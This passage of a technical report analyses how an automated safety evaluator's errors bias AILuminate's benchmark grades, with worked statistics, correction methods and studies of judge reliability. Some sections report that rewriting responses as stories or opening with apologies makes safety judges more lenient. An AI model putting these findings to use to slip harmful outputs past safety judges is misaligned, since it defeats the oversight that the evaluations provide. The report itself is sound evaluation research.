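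### Re-rating only the flagged responses

A much simpler correction is for people to re-rate every response the evaluator flags and count only the violations they confirm. In the illustrative test, they would read 912 of the 12,000 responses and report a violation rate of 4.75%, the lower end of the error band, when the true rate is 5%.

This method doesn't use an estimate of b, so uncertainty about b doesn't affect the result. The remaining error is an undercount, because nobody re-reads the 30 violations that the evaluator marked safe. The confirmed score is always t(1 − a), so the method suits an evaluator that misses few violations, as AILuminate's developers say theirs does. With a false-safe rate of 80%, the same system would get a confirmed score of 1%, and the flagged responses would not reveal the error.

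The raters also have to be right. If they mislabel 2% of each class at random, they confirm about 565 responses and the score drops only to 4.7%. The bigger risk is that they defer to the evaluator because they know it flagged every response they see. If they wrongly upheld 30% of the false alarms, the score would be 5.6% (own arithmetic). Mixing in some responses that the evaluator called safe, without marking which is which, makes deference harder.

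Those extra responses can also fix the undercount. If raters read all 912 flagged responses and a random 1,000 of the 11,088 judged safe, they would expect to find about three missed violations, each representing about eleven in the full set. Adding the missed violations at that weight brings the expected estimate to 5%. The next table compares the options for the illustrative system, with sampling error included in every margin (own arithmetic).

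| Method | Responses people read | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, random sample | 912 | 5% | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, random sample | 912 | 5% | ±1.3 points |
| PPI++, random sample | 912 | 5% | ±1.0 points |
| Re-rate every flagged response | 912 | 4.75% | ±0.4 points |
| Re-rate every flagged response and 1,000 safe ones | 1,912 | 5% | ±0.5 points |
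| Human labels for everything | 12,000 | 5% | ±0.4 points |

For the same amount of reading, re-rating the flagged responses gives a margin of error well under half that of PPI++, but it undercounts violations by a quarter of a point. The margin is smaller because nearly all the violations are among the flagged responses, while a random sample consists mostly of responses that everyone agrees are fine.

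The sample of safe verdicts shouldn't be too small. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that use software tools, had a person re-rate 83 responses covering all four of the judge's verdicts, then reweighted the results to match 16,822 responses. The estimated harmful share fell from the judge's 94.8% to 82.5%, but the interval ran from 69.4% to 92.9% because a few rare disagreements carried a lot of weight. In the illustrative test, finding one missed violation among 100 responses judged safe would add almost a point to the score.

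Which correction method takes less rating time depends on how many systems the benchmark tests. If three raters each spend two minutes on a response, re-rating the illustrative system's 912 flagged responses takes about 91 hours, against 1,200 hours for all 12,000 responses. The illustrative reference system, with 581 flagged responses, would take 58 hours, and the much weaker system from the earlier example, with 3,672, would take 367. Measuring a and b precisely for Rogan–Gladen, with about 4,500 nonviolating and 100 violating labels, takes 460 hours, not counting the time needed to find the violations, and leaves a wider margin of about 0.8 points. Those labels are needed only once, so Rogan–Gladen takes less total time after about five systems like the illustrative one (own arithmetic), provided the evaluator's error rates are the same on all of them.

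## What grading against a reference system cancels and what it leaves

Every AILuminate grade below Excellent depends on the ratio of the tested system's score to the reference system's. Dividing by the reference removes the effect of missed violations when the evaluator raises no false alarms. When it does raise them, the ratio makes systems look more alike than they are. Ghosh and colleagues are therefore partly right when they argue that the two scores have the same bias, "substantially mitigating this effect's impact on grades".

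### What happens to the ratio

For now, we assume that the evaluator has the same two error rates on both systems. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, a paper on medical database studies, makes the same assumption about two groups of patients and warns that researchers need to justify it.

Let r be the reference system's true violating rate and J stand for 1 − a − b. Each system's expected score is b plus J times its true rate, so the measured ratio is:

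S\* = (b + Jt) ÷ (b + Jr)

If b is zero, J cancels and the ratio is t ÷ r, the true ratio. An evaluator that missed half of all violations but raised no false alarms would halve both scores and still give the right grade on the relative scale.

If b is above zero, the formula adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Rearranging shows by how much:

S\* = w + (1 − w) × (t ÷ r), where w = b ÷ (b + Jr)

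The measured ratio is a weighted average of 1 and the true ratio. The weight on 1, w, is the score of a perfectly safe system divided by the reference system's score. In the illustrative example, w is 3 ÷ 4.84, or 62%, so the measured ratio is only 38% as far from 1 as the true ratio is.

The table shows the effect on five systems, all graded with the illustrative evaluator against a reference whose true rate is 2%. The third column divides each system's measured score by the reference's true rate, to show what the grades would be if nothing offset the bias (own arithmetic).

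| True violating rate | True ratio and grade | Bias in the tested score only | Same bias in both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0, Excellent | 1.50, Fair | 0.62, Good |
| 0.5% | 0.25, Very Good | 1.73, Fair | 0.71, Good |
| 2% | 1, Good | 2.42, Fair | 1, Good |
| 5% | 2.5, Fair | 3.80, Poor | 1.57, Fair |
| 8% | 4, Poor | 5.18, Poor | 2.14, Fair |

Dividing a system's score by the reference's fully cancels the evaluator's errors if the two systems are equally safe. It also moves the two safest systems closer to their true grades, but it changes the 8% system's grade from Poor, which is correct, to Fair. The errors multiply the 8% system's score by 1.3 and the reference's by 2.4, so the division overcorrects. An evaluator tuned to be cautious therefore produces grades that are too lenient for systems less safe than the reference.

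Epidemiologists have documented the same effect. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives a worked example in which an event happens to 10% of people exposed to a risk factor and 5% of everyone else, so the true ratio is 2. If records miss 10% of events and wrongly report one for 5% of unaffected people, the measured ratio is 1.46.

Ratios below 1 also move towards 1. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated vaccines that greatly cut the odds of infection. When the test missed some cases equally often in both groups but raised no false alarms, the estimated odds ratio was 1% to 3% too high. When the test wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people, the estimate was 8% to 38% too high, a range that includes scenarios where the test also missed cases more often in one group. These errors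 made the vaccine look less effective than it was. In the same way, false-unsafe verdicts make an unusually safe chatbot look closer to the reference system than it is.

### Strict evaluators and small differences

For the ratio, a single number captures the evaluator's accuracy. The likelihood ratio D = (1 − a) ÷ b is how many times likelier the evaluator is to flag a violating response than an acceptable one. In terms of D, the measured ratio is:

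S\* = (1 + (D − 1)t) ÷ (1 + (D − 1)r)

The illustrative evaluator's D is about 32. Halving its false-safe rate would barely change D and would raise the 5% system's ratio only from 1.57 to 1.58. Halving its false-unsafe rate would double D and raise the ratio to 1.83, closer to the true 2.5 (own arithmetic).

The next table applies the formula to two evaluators from earlier sections, the three-member ensemble with independent errors and the email classifier that Bista and colleagues tested before and after capping its false alarms. The true ratio is 2.5 in every case, which earns a grade of Fair (own arithmetic).

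| Evaluator | a | b | Measured ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, any one flags | 0.3% | 8.7% | 1.26 | Good |
| Claude Sonnet 4, before the cap | 6.2% | 4.0% | 1.46 | Good |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after the cap | 12.5% | 0.8% | 2.03 | Fair |
| Ensemble, majority flags | 6.1% | 0.3% | 2.31 | Fair |
| Misses half, no false alarms | 50% | 0% | 2.50 | Fair |

The any-one rule catches nearly every violation but gives the worst ratio. AILuminate's developers also tuned their evaluator to reduce false-safe errors, although these are the kind the ratio can cancel. If they wanted the reference system to cancel as much evaluator error as possible, they should have prioritized minimizing the false-unsafe rate.

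Missed violations do distort the ratio once there are some false alarms, though. With a false-safe rate of 80% and a false-unsafe rate of 3%, the measured ratio would be only 1.15 (own arithmetic), because so few of the flagged responses would be real violations.

*Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies*, which simulated studies of animal disease, also found that errors in the risk ratio depended mainly on false alarms and on how common the disease was. It recommends a test that wrongly flags fewer than 5% of healthy animals. The illustrative evaluator's false-alarm rate of 3% meets that standard, but the evaluator still shrinks the ratio from 2.5 to 1.57 because the reference system's violations are rarer than the evaluator's false alarms.

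### Whether a safe system can earn Very Good

A system needs a measured ratio of 0.5 or less to be graded Very Good. A system that never violates the policy has the lowest expected ratio, b ÷ (b + Jr). That ratio is at most 0.5 only if b is no larger than Jr, meaning that false alarms on a perfectly safe system are no more common than correctly flagged violations from the reference.

The illustrative evaluator fails this test because b is 3% and Jr is 1.84%. Its false-unsafe rate would have to fall to about 1.9% before even a perfect system's expected score would earn Very Good, and to about 0.9% before the expected score of the system with a true rate of 0.5% would (own arithmetic).

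Excellent is the only absolute grade, so grading against the reference does not cancel evaluator error for that grade. With the illustrative evaluator, a perfect system would therefore get Good, the same grade as the reference.

AILuminate's real reference scores much higher than the illustrative one, and four of the 15 systems that MLCommons graded in English did earn Very Good. Those four grades limit how bad the compression can be. Each system scored no more than half the reference's score, and no system's expected score is below b, so b is at most about half the reference's score and w at most about 50%. (Sampling error makes that limit slightly fuzzy.)

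The limit on b can also be expressed as a percentage. The boundaries in MLCommons' report on Claude 3.5 Haiku imply a reference for each of the twelve categories, and these references average 18.7%. The overall reference can't be higher than that average, because MLCommons takes the worse of two systems separately in each category. The overall boundary for Very Good is therefore at most about 9.4%, and the evaluator's average false-unsafe rate on the systems that earned that grade can't be higher than that either (own arithmetic).

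MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a related test that adds attacks designed to bypass safeguards, puts the boundary for Very Good at 7.7%. Three of its 39 anonymized systems earned that grade on the prompts without attacks. If both benchmarks use the same evaluator, its false-unsafe rate on safe systems is probably below about 8%.

These limits still allow a wide range of compression. The table converts the grade boundaries into true ratios for four values of w. The 16% row corresponds to a false-unsafe rate of 3% and a reference score of 18.7% (own arithmetic).

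| Weight on 1 (w) | Very Good up to | Good up to | Poor from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, no false alarms | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 16%, AILuminate if b is 3% | 0.40 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 50%, the limit for AILuminate | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 62%, the illustrative example | nobody | 2.3 | 6.3 |

If AILuminate's false-unsafe rate is around 3%, its relative grades are nearly as accurate as the developers hope. If it is around 9%, a system could break the policy almost five times as often as the reference and still avoid a Poor grade. The developers call the rate high, which makes 3% less likely, but "high" could describe a wide range of rates.

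Either way, readers shouldn't take the published grade descriptions literally. MLCommons' main page defines Poor as more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, but the grade is based on unsafe verdicts. If some of those verdicts are false alarms, a system with three times as many unsafe verdicts as the reference has more than three times as many violations.

### Three ways to put a band on the ratio

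Ghosh and colleagues propagate their error band from the score to the ratio and the grade. The result depends heavily on how the reference is treated.

The illustrative system under test has a band from 4.75% (false alarms removed) to 7.85% (missed violations added). The reference system scored 4.84%, and the same calculation gives it a band from 1.9% to 4.94%.

Holding the reference at 4.84% gives ratios from 4.75 ÷ 4.84 = 0.98 to 7.85 ÷ 4.84 = 1.62, or grades from Good to Fair. The true ratio of 2.5 is outside this range because the calculation corrects the tested system's rate but leaves the reference rate inflated.

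A tester could instead let both scores vary independently. The lowest ratio is then the tested system's lower end divided by the reference's upper end, 4.75 ÷ 4.94 = 0.96, and the highest is the tested system's upper end divided by the reference's lower end, 7.85 ÷ 1.9 = 4.13. This band does contain 2.5, but it covers every grade from Good to Poor. It also includes combinations that make no sense for a single evaluator, such as removing every false alarm from the reference's score and none from the tested system's.

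Applying the same correction to both systems avoids that. Removing false alarms from both gives 4.75 ÷ 1.9 = 2.5, and adding missed violations to both gives 7.85 ÷ 4.94 = 1.59, so the whole band falls within the Fair grade. The table shows the results of the three methods for three of the systems (own arithmetic).

| True rate | True ratio | Measured ratio | Reference fixed | Varied independently | Same correction to both |
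|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.10 to 0.72 | 0.10 to 1.83 | 0.25 to 0.71 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.57 | 0.98 to 1.62 | 0.96 to 4.13 | 1.59 to 2.50 |
| 8% | 4 | 2.14 | 1.57 to 2.22 | 1.54 to 5.66 | 2.18 to 4.00 |

The measured ratio of 1.57 is just outside the last band because both corrections move the ratio away from 1. The true ratio is always at the end calculated by removing false alarms, since that leaves each score equal to the true rate times 1 − a, and the 1 − a cancels in the ratio.

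Ghosh and colleagues don't say which method they used. They first describe the band's effect on grades and then say that the reference's shared bias softens it, which suggests they held the reference fixed. If so, their band overstates how much better a weak system might be and understates how much worse.

### Re-rating both systems

A benchmark can also measure the end of the band that gives the right ratio. If people re-rate every flagged response from both systems and count only the violations they confirm, the illustrative scores become 4.75% and 1.9%. Both are slightly too low, but their ratio, 2.5, is correct. The undercount doesn't affect a grade based on that ratio, as long as the evaluator misses the same share of violations in both systems.

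Re-rating only the tested system would be worse than re-rating neither system. Its ratio would be 4.75 ÷ 4.84, or 0.98, so a system that breaks the policy two and a half times as often as the reference would look slightly safer.

Raters who defer to the evaluator bring back some of the compression. If they wrongly upheld 30% of the false alarms for both systems, the ratio would be about 2.0. Random mistakes distort the ratio less. Raters who mislabelled 2% of each true class would still get about 2.45 (own arithmetic).

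If an evaluator raises many false alarms, people could check every response it rates unacceptable. Ghosh and colleagues list this remedy in the appendix to their paper but mark it as not adopted. The checks would be feasible because every system is graded against the same reference, so people would have to re-rate the reference's flagged responses only once.

Re-rating AILuminate's composite reference would take more work than re-rating a single system, because it might change which of the composite's two systems supplies the score. With measured scores of no more than 18.7% each, the two systems would have at most about 4,500 responses to re-rate for each language and version. Three raters spending two minutes each on every response would need about 450 hours in total (own arithmetic).

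### How precisely the benchmark knows the reference

The reference's score has its own sampling error, and dividing by an uncertain number makes the ratio uncertain too. For two independent scores from n prompts each, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately:

√[(1 − S) ÷ (nS) + (1 − S of the reference) ÷ (n × S of the reference)]

The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × standard error) to the ratio multiplied by the same factor. The table gives the results for the illustrative systems before and after re-rating (own arithmetic).

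| | Reference's score | Its margin, as a share of the score | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's count, 12,000 prompts | 4.84% | 8% | 1.42 to 1.74 |
| Evaluator's count, 1,000 prompts | 4.84% | 27% | 1.11 to 2.23 |
| Re-rated, 12,000 prompts | 1.9% | 13% | 2.15 to 2.91 |
| Re-rated, 1,000 prompts | 1.9% | 45% | 1.48 to 4.22 |

Re-rating removes the bias but increases the relative sampling error, because fewer unsafe responses remain to count. It is still worth doing for the overall grade, because the whole re-rated interval is within Fair. For a single category, the re-rated interval runs from the top of Good into Poor, so 1,000 prompts are too few to grade such safe systems reliably.

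The safer system in a comparison usually contributes more of the uncertainty in the ratio. Here the reference is the safer system, and it accounts for about 62% of the variance in the uncorrected ratio. If the reference had by chance scored 5.22%, the top of its margin, instead of 4.84%, the tested system's ratio would have been 1.46 and its grade Good (own arithmetic).

AILuminate's actual references have higher scores, so their relative margins are smaller, at about 17% for hate, 11% for indiscriminate weapons and probably around 4% overall (own arithmetic). Related prompts would widen all of these margins. Giving both systems the same prompts should narrow the ratio's interval somewhat, because harder prompts tend to raise both scores.

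Choosing the reference also introduces error. MLCommons takes the worse of two scores, which is too high on average because random error affects which score is worse. If two equally safe systems each had an expected score of 4.84% on 1,000 prompts, with independent errors, the higher score would average about 8% above that value in relative terms (own arithmetic). This makes grades in that category slightly easier to earn. Picking the two best small systems in the first place biases the reference scores downward, because a system whose score is low by chance is more likely to be picked.

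Testing the reference on more prompts would reduce these errors for every graded system at once. According to MLCommons, the practice and official sets are balanced so that a system should score similarly on both. Using all 24,000 prompts from the two sets would cut the reference's illustrative overall margin from 8% to under 6% (own arithmetic). But the practice prompts are public, so MLCommons would first have to check that the reference's developers hadn't trained on them.

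### Why grade on a relative scale at all

Despite these problems, a system with a higher true rate always has a higher expected ratio if error rates are equal across systems and a and b add up to less than 100%. The evaluator's bias shrinks the gaps between systems without changing their order. An error in the reference's score moves all the ratios up or down together, so it doesn't affect the order either. Ranking systems by their raw scores would preserve the order just as well, but a relative grade also shows a buyer how a product compares with a known standard.

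The ratio also depends less on the evaluator's strictness than the percentage does, though strictness still affects it. Switching the independent ensemble from majority voting to the any-one rule raises the 5% system's score from 4.9% to 13.3%, a factor of 2.7. The ratio falls from 2.31 to 1.26, a factor of 1.8 (own arithmetic).

Nobody has established what percentage of unsafe answers to AILuminate's prompts would be acceptable, and the prompts are much more hazardous than ordinary conversation. A comparison with the best small open models is easier for a buyer to interpret, and the standard rises as those models improve.

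MLCommons isn't entirely consistent about what the comparison means. On its results pages, it describes Good as a competitive level of safety, but in its FAQ it also calls Good the minimum acceptable level. It also says that good grades indicate risk no higher than the reference's, but Good includes systems with up to 1.5 times the reference's score.

A relative grade can also change when the tested system hasn't. Gemma 2 9b earned Very Good in English and Good in MLCommons' French results. The model might be less safe in French, the French reference might be stronger relative to it, or the evaluator might make different errors in French. The two grades alone aren't enough to tell which of these explains the difference.

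A benchmark can also compare a system with a group of models instead of dividing by one reference. garak's *Calibration*, part of the documentation for a tool that probes language models for weaknesses, describes comparing a model's pass rate with the average and variation across a "bag" of recent models. Suppose a benchmark subtracts the group's average score from a system's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the evaluator's error rates are the same for every model, subtracting removes b and dividing removes J, so both kinds of evaluator error cancel.

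For example, if the group's true rates average 4% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the illustrative system is half a standard deviation above average. The measured rates would average 6.68% with a standard deviation of 1.84 points, so the system's measured rate of 7.6% would also be half a standard deviation above average (own arithmetic). Sampling error would still add noise to the score, and the grade would depend on which models are in the group. But a strict evaluator would distort this score far less than it distorts AILuminate's ratio.

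The ratio will become more compressed as small open models get safer, unless the evaluator improves too. For example, if a system always breaks the policy 2.5 times as often as the reference, the ratio measured with the illustrative evaluator will fall further below 2.5 as the reference gets safer (own arithmetic).

| Reference's true rate | Tested system's true rate | Measured ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
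| 10% | 25% | 2.13 | Fair |
| 2% | 5% | 1.57 | Fair |
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.35 | Good |
| 0.5% | 1.25% | 1.20 | Good |

The compression stays constant only if the evaluator's false-unsafe rate falls about as fast as the reference's true violating rate. For example, if the best small models halve their violations, the false-unsafe rate also has to fall by about half.

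## Checking whether the evaluator errs equally on different systems

Grading against a reference offsets the evaluator's bias only if the evaluator makes both kinds of error at similar rates on the two systems. Suppose the tested system and the reference both truly violate the policy in 2% of responses, and the evaluator misses 5% of the violations from each. If the evaluator flags 3% of the reference's acceptable responses but 6% of the tested system's, the reference scores 4.84% and the tested system scores 7.78%. The ratio of the tested system's score to the reference's is 1.61, so the tested system gets Fair instead of Good, although the two systems are equally safe (own arithmetic).

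### How large a gap changes the grade

With everything else fixed, the tested system would be graded Very Good if the evaluator flagged 0.5% of its acceptable responses, Good at 3%, Fair at 6% and Poor at 13%. A gap in the false-safe rate hardly matters here because the tested system produces so few violations. Even if the evaluator missed all of them, the ratio would be 0.61, which is still Good (own arithmetic).

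AILuminate's real reference is much less safe than the illustrative one, so its grades are less sensitive to differences in the evaluator's error rates between systems. Suppose the real reference's overall score were 18.7%, the highest it could be, and the evaluator had the illustrative error rates on it. The false-unsafe rate on an equally safe system would have to be about 11 points higher to change that system's grade from Good to Fair. A ten-point gap in the false-safe rate would change the ratio by about 9% (own arithmetic).

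An evaluator can apply the same rules to every system and still have different error rates on them. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of refusals and 8% of acceptable responses that discuss the question. Its false-unsafe rate is then 3% on a system where two-thirds of the acceptable responses are refusals, and 6% on one where 27% are (own arithmetic). The second system gets the worse grade even though it is just as safe and probably more useful.

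A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal whether it errs equally on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge misses 24% of the first system's violations and flags 16% of its acceptable responses, while for the second system it misses 10% and flags 30% (own arithmetic). If only 5% of responses were violations, the same error rates would give scores of 19% and 33%.

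That example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real one. Earlier researchers noticed that two different judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, and that this rarely happened with other models.

### Accuracy under shifts of system, attack and topic

The largest human-labelled study here is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, with 6,642 labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, under five attack conditions, and compared four judges with the human labels. For one comparison they kept 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

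Many judges did little better than that. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Because the classes are balanced, accuracy is 1 − (a + b)/2, where a and b are the two error rates, so these rates add up to 110% for Llama and 84% for Gemma (own arithmetic). At least one rate must differ between the two samples, but we can't tell which one from accuracy alone.

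The gap is less certain than it looks. If the 20 pairings were about equal in size, each had roughly 137 responses, and the 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points (own arithmetic). The researchers also chose this contrast from many as an illustration.

Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5. For JailJudge on Llama's responses, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

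The sample contains only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it has few plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge correctly. These results therefore don't show that an evaluator performs at chance on a normal benchmark run. The study is good evidence that accuracy falls and varies on hard cases, but weak evidence about how far the false-unsafe rate differs between two chatbots answering AILuminate's prompts.

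Accuracy also varied by topic. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. Some of that rise is due to chance, since the researchers chose the requests by accuracy on the same data.

AILuminate is partly protected against topic effects. Within a hazard category, the tested system and the reference face the same topic, so a topic that is hard to judge is hard for both. The overall grade is less protected. If, for every system, the evaluator misses 2% of violations about weapons and 30% of those about defamation, a system whose violations are mostly defamation will have a higher overall false-safe rate than one whose violations are mostly about weapons.

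### Both error rates under shifts of style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured both error rates while changing only the writing style of the responses. They took 100 labelled responses, 50 harmful and 50 harmless, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as formal news or as a story. A human annotator who couldn't see the original labels agreed with them on 99% to 100% of the rewritten responses, so the rewriting almost never changed whether a response was harmful.

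The story style had the largest effect. The ratio in the table's last column (own arithmetic) is calculated for a hypothetical case in which a reference writes normally, a tested system writes in the story style, and both truly violate the policy in 5% of responses. The ratio should therefore be 1.

| Judge | a, original | a, story | b, original | b, story | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
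| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% | 0.65 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% | 1.36 |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% | 0.62 |

With ShieldGemma as the evaluator, a storytelling style alone would earn a grade of Very Good. Three of the judges became more lenient and Llama Guard became slightly stricter, so a style does not always shift the score in the same direction.

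Each rate is calculated from 50 responses, so a six-point change is only three responses. The 24-point rise in the HarmBench classifier's false-safe rate is much larger than chance would likely produce, but chance could explain the changes in the false-unsafe rates, which determine most of the ratios.

A difference between systems in the false-safe rate matters more after people re-rate the flagged responses, because re-rating removes any difference in false alarms but not in missed violations. If the HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the reference's violations and 36% of the tested system's, the confirmed ratio for two equally safe systems would be 0.64 ÷ 0.88, or 0.73 (own arithmetic).

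Apologies are more common in chatbot responses than storytelling, and they can bias a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which response was safer in each of 2,303 pairs. When they paired a response with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology, the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy so often that the copy's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points.

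A more realistic test compared responses from two different models, with the apology added to only one model's responses. This moved that model's win rate by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges, by 15 points for the most sensitive judge, and by 8 points the other way for Command R. These results are preferences between two responses, so they can't be converted into a false-safe or false-unsafe rate. But they make it likely that some judges will give too many safe verdicts to a system that habitually apologises before complying.

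A system's habits can also conflict with the evaluator's own definition of "safe". *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a safety definition that differed from their own. AILuminate's rule on specialized advice, which accepts any advice with a disclaimer, may be such a definition. A judge whose own definition treats confident investment advice as unsafe would keep flagging a system that gives it with a disclaimer and would rarely flag one that declines. MLCommons fine-tuned some members of its evaluator ensemble on this policy, which should reduce the problem for those members.

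### Languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, compared automated graders with people in ten languages. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, the exercise tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B on benchmarks that included AILuminate. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that Singapore ran the tests in every language, and each member then had people review the responses and the grader's performance in the language that member knew best.

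Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports on more than 6,000 translated prompts. It reports that the automated and human verdicts differed materially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

A later joint exercise looked at agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the judges in that exercise often disagreed with human annotators and couldn't reliably replace them.

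An evaluator that is bad at Telugu is less of a problem for grades within Telugu, because the reference also answers in Telugu and is subject to similar errors. The errors become unequal if one system slips into English or writes less natural Telugu than the other. Comparisons between languages, such as Gemma 2 9b's grades in English and French, lack this protection.

### Swapping the evaluator

An easier experiment keeps the responses fixed and replaces the evaluator. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this with garak, running 25 categories of attack against three models and collecting about 23,000 responses. garak's own evaluators, which mostly match keywords and patterns, disagreed with Grok 4.1 on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories and on more than half in six. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% in one category to 97% in another.

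The researchers then used GPT-5.2 as a third evaluator for the 22 unstable categories. Its verdicts matched Grok's on 89% of responses and those of garak's evaluators on 72%, though garak's evaluators matched it more often than Grok did in four categories. To check GPT-5.2, one researcher labelled 200 responses and agreed with it on 93%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used human labels for all 596 responses in its comparison. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of its unsafe verdicts were wrong. It therefore overestimated the rate of harmful responses by about 17% relative to the human labels (this report's calculation). General chat models used as judges underestimated the rate.

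Both studies show that a percentage depends on the evaluator, but they don't show that an evaluator errs unequally on different systems. A strict evaluator and a lenient one could produce different percentages even if each erred at the same rate on every system.

If swapping one better-than-chance evaluator for another reverses the order of two systems, by more than sampling error can explain, at least one of the evaluators errs unequally on them. A better-than-chance evaluator that errs equally on both systems keeps their true order. A change in the ratio between the two systems' percentages isn't enough to show unequal error, because a higher false-unsafe rate pulls that ratio towards 1 even when the rate is the same for both systems.

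This check needs no human labels, but passing it is only weak evidence that an evaluator errs equally on different systems, because two evaluators may share the same bias against one system's style. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several requests but were usually wrong about them.

### Rankings that came out wrong

In that paper, correcting for evaluator error also changed a ranking, but of attacks instead of systems. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its unsafe verdicts that were right. A developer relying on the raw figures would have defended against the wrong attack first.

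In Fiedler's biology comparison, the clearest case of a wrong ranking, both judges ranked Qwen 2.5 7B above Gemma 3 12B, although Gemma 3 12B was more accurate. This happened because the judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, each rejected about 25% of Gemma 3 12B's correct answers but only 1% and 2.5% of Qwen's, respectively.

Some of those rejections may have been fair. The judges saw the reasoning without the final letter and had to decide whether it was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key covers only the letter. If Gemma often reached the right letter through weak reasoning, the judges could fairly have rejected answers that matched the key.

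### Where error rates held steady

Fiedler's data also contain the best evidence that a judge's error rates can be stable across systems. Four subjects, two judges and two error rates give 16 comparisons between Gemma 3 and Qwen. In 12 of them, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, and in four of the eight subject-judge pairings, neither error rate clearly differed. For example, Gemma 4 31B, as judge, wrongly accepted 37.6% of Gemma 3's incorrect law answers and 36.3% of Qwen's.

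However, the intervals are wide, and none of the 12 rules out a five-point difference. For systems like the illustrative pair, a difference of that size could change the grade from Good to Fair.

In *Know Thy Judge*, rewriting responses as bullet points changed neither error rate by more than two percentage points for three of the four judges (ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and WildGuard). Eiras and colleagues found that accuracy improved slightly for all four.

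Response length also seems to have little effect on judges' verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened responses without changing their meaning, and no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. Adding a friendly offer of further help at the end had no larger effect. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors vary with length, because other researchers found that measured attack success falls as responses get longer. But the longer responses in that research could also differ in content, so Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test, which kept meaning the same, is better evidence.

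Erez and colleagues say that the uncertainty caused by the evaluator depends mainly on the type of attack and hardly at all on the model. If that held generally, benchmark developers could measure the error rates once for each attack type and reuse them for other models. But Erez and colleagues seem to have calculated the uncertainty from a single agreement rate per attack category, which would make it the same for all three models by construction.

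The evidence doesn't justify assuming by default that an evaluator errs equally on different systems, or that it errs unequally. Error rates are sometimes close across systems, particularly when responses differ in ordinary ways in format and length, and sometimes far apart. No published study has compared both the false-safe and false-unsafe rates of AILuminate's own evaluator on two of the systems it graded.

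### Reusing one validation sample

A tester who measures a and b on one system and applies them to another assumes that, once the true label is fixed, nothing else about the system affects the verdict. Lee and colleagues make this assumption when they reuse a validation sample. If a′ and b′ are the borrowed rates and a and b the real ones, the corrected score is off by:

[(1 − t)(b − b′) − t(a − a′)] ÷ (1 − a′ − b′)

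In the example with false-unsafe rates of 3% and 6%, correcting the tested system's score with the reference's error rates gives 5.2% instead of 2%. The corrected ratio is 2.6, much worse than the uncorrected 1.61 (own arithmetic). Correction removes the false alarms that the two systems share, so the tested system's extra ones raise the ratio more.

PPI++ doesn't avoid the assumption. Fiedler proves that if it borrows another system's labels and remains unbiased, it turns into the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

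Reusing error rates can work under the weaker assumption that the evaluator's errors depend on whether a response is a refusal or a full answer, but not on which system wrote it. The tester can then measure the error rate for each type once and weight the two rates by each system's share of refusals and full answers. With the invented rates of 0.5% and 8%, this would give the correct 3% and 6%. The method requires a reliable way to sort the responses, and it fails if another difference between the systems, such as tone, also affects the errors.

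### A test before comparing two systems

The direct test is to have raters label a sample of responses from each system without knowing which system wrote them. The samples should come from the same prompts, so that a difference in topics isn't mistaken for a difference between systems.

The tester then calculates both error rates for each system and an interval for each difference. For the false-unsafe rates b₁ and b₂, measured on m₁ and m₂ acceptable responses, the approximate 95% interval is:

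(b₁ − b₂) ± 1.96 × √[b₁(1 − b₁)/m₁ + b₂(1 − b₂)/m₂]

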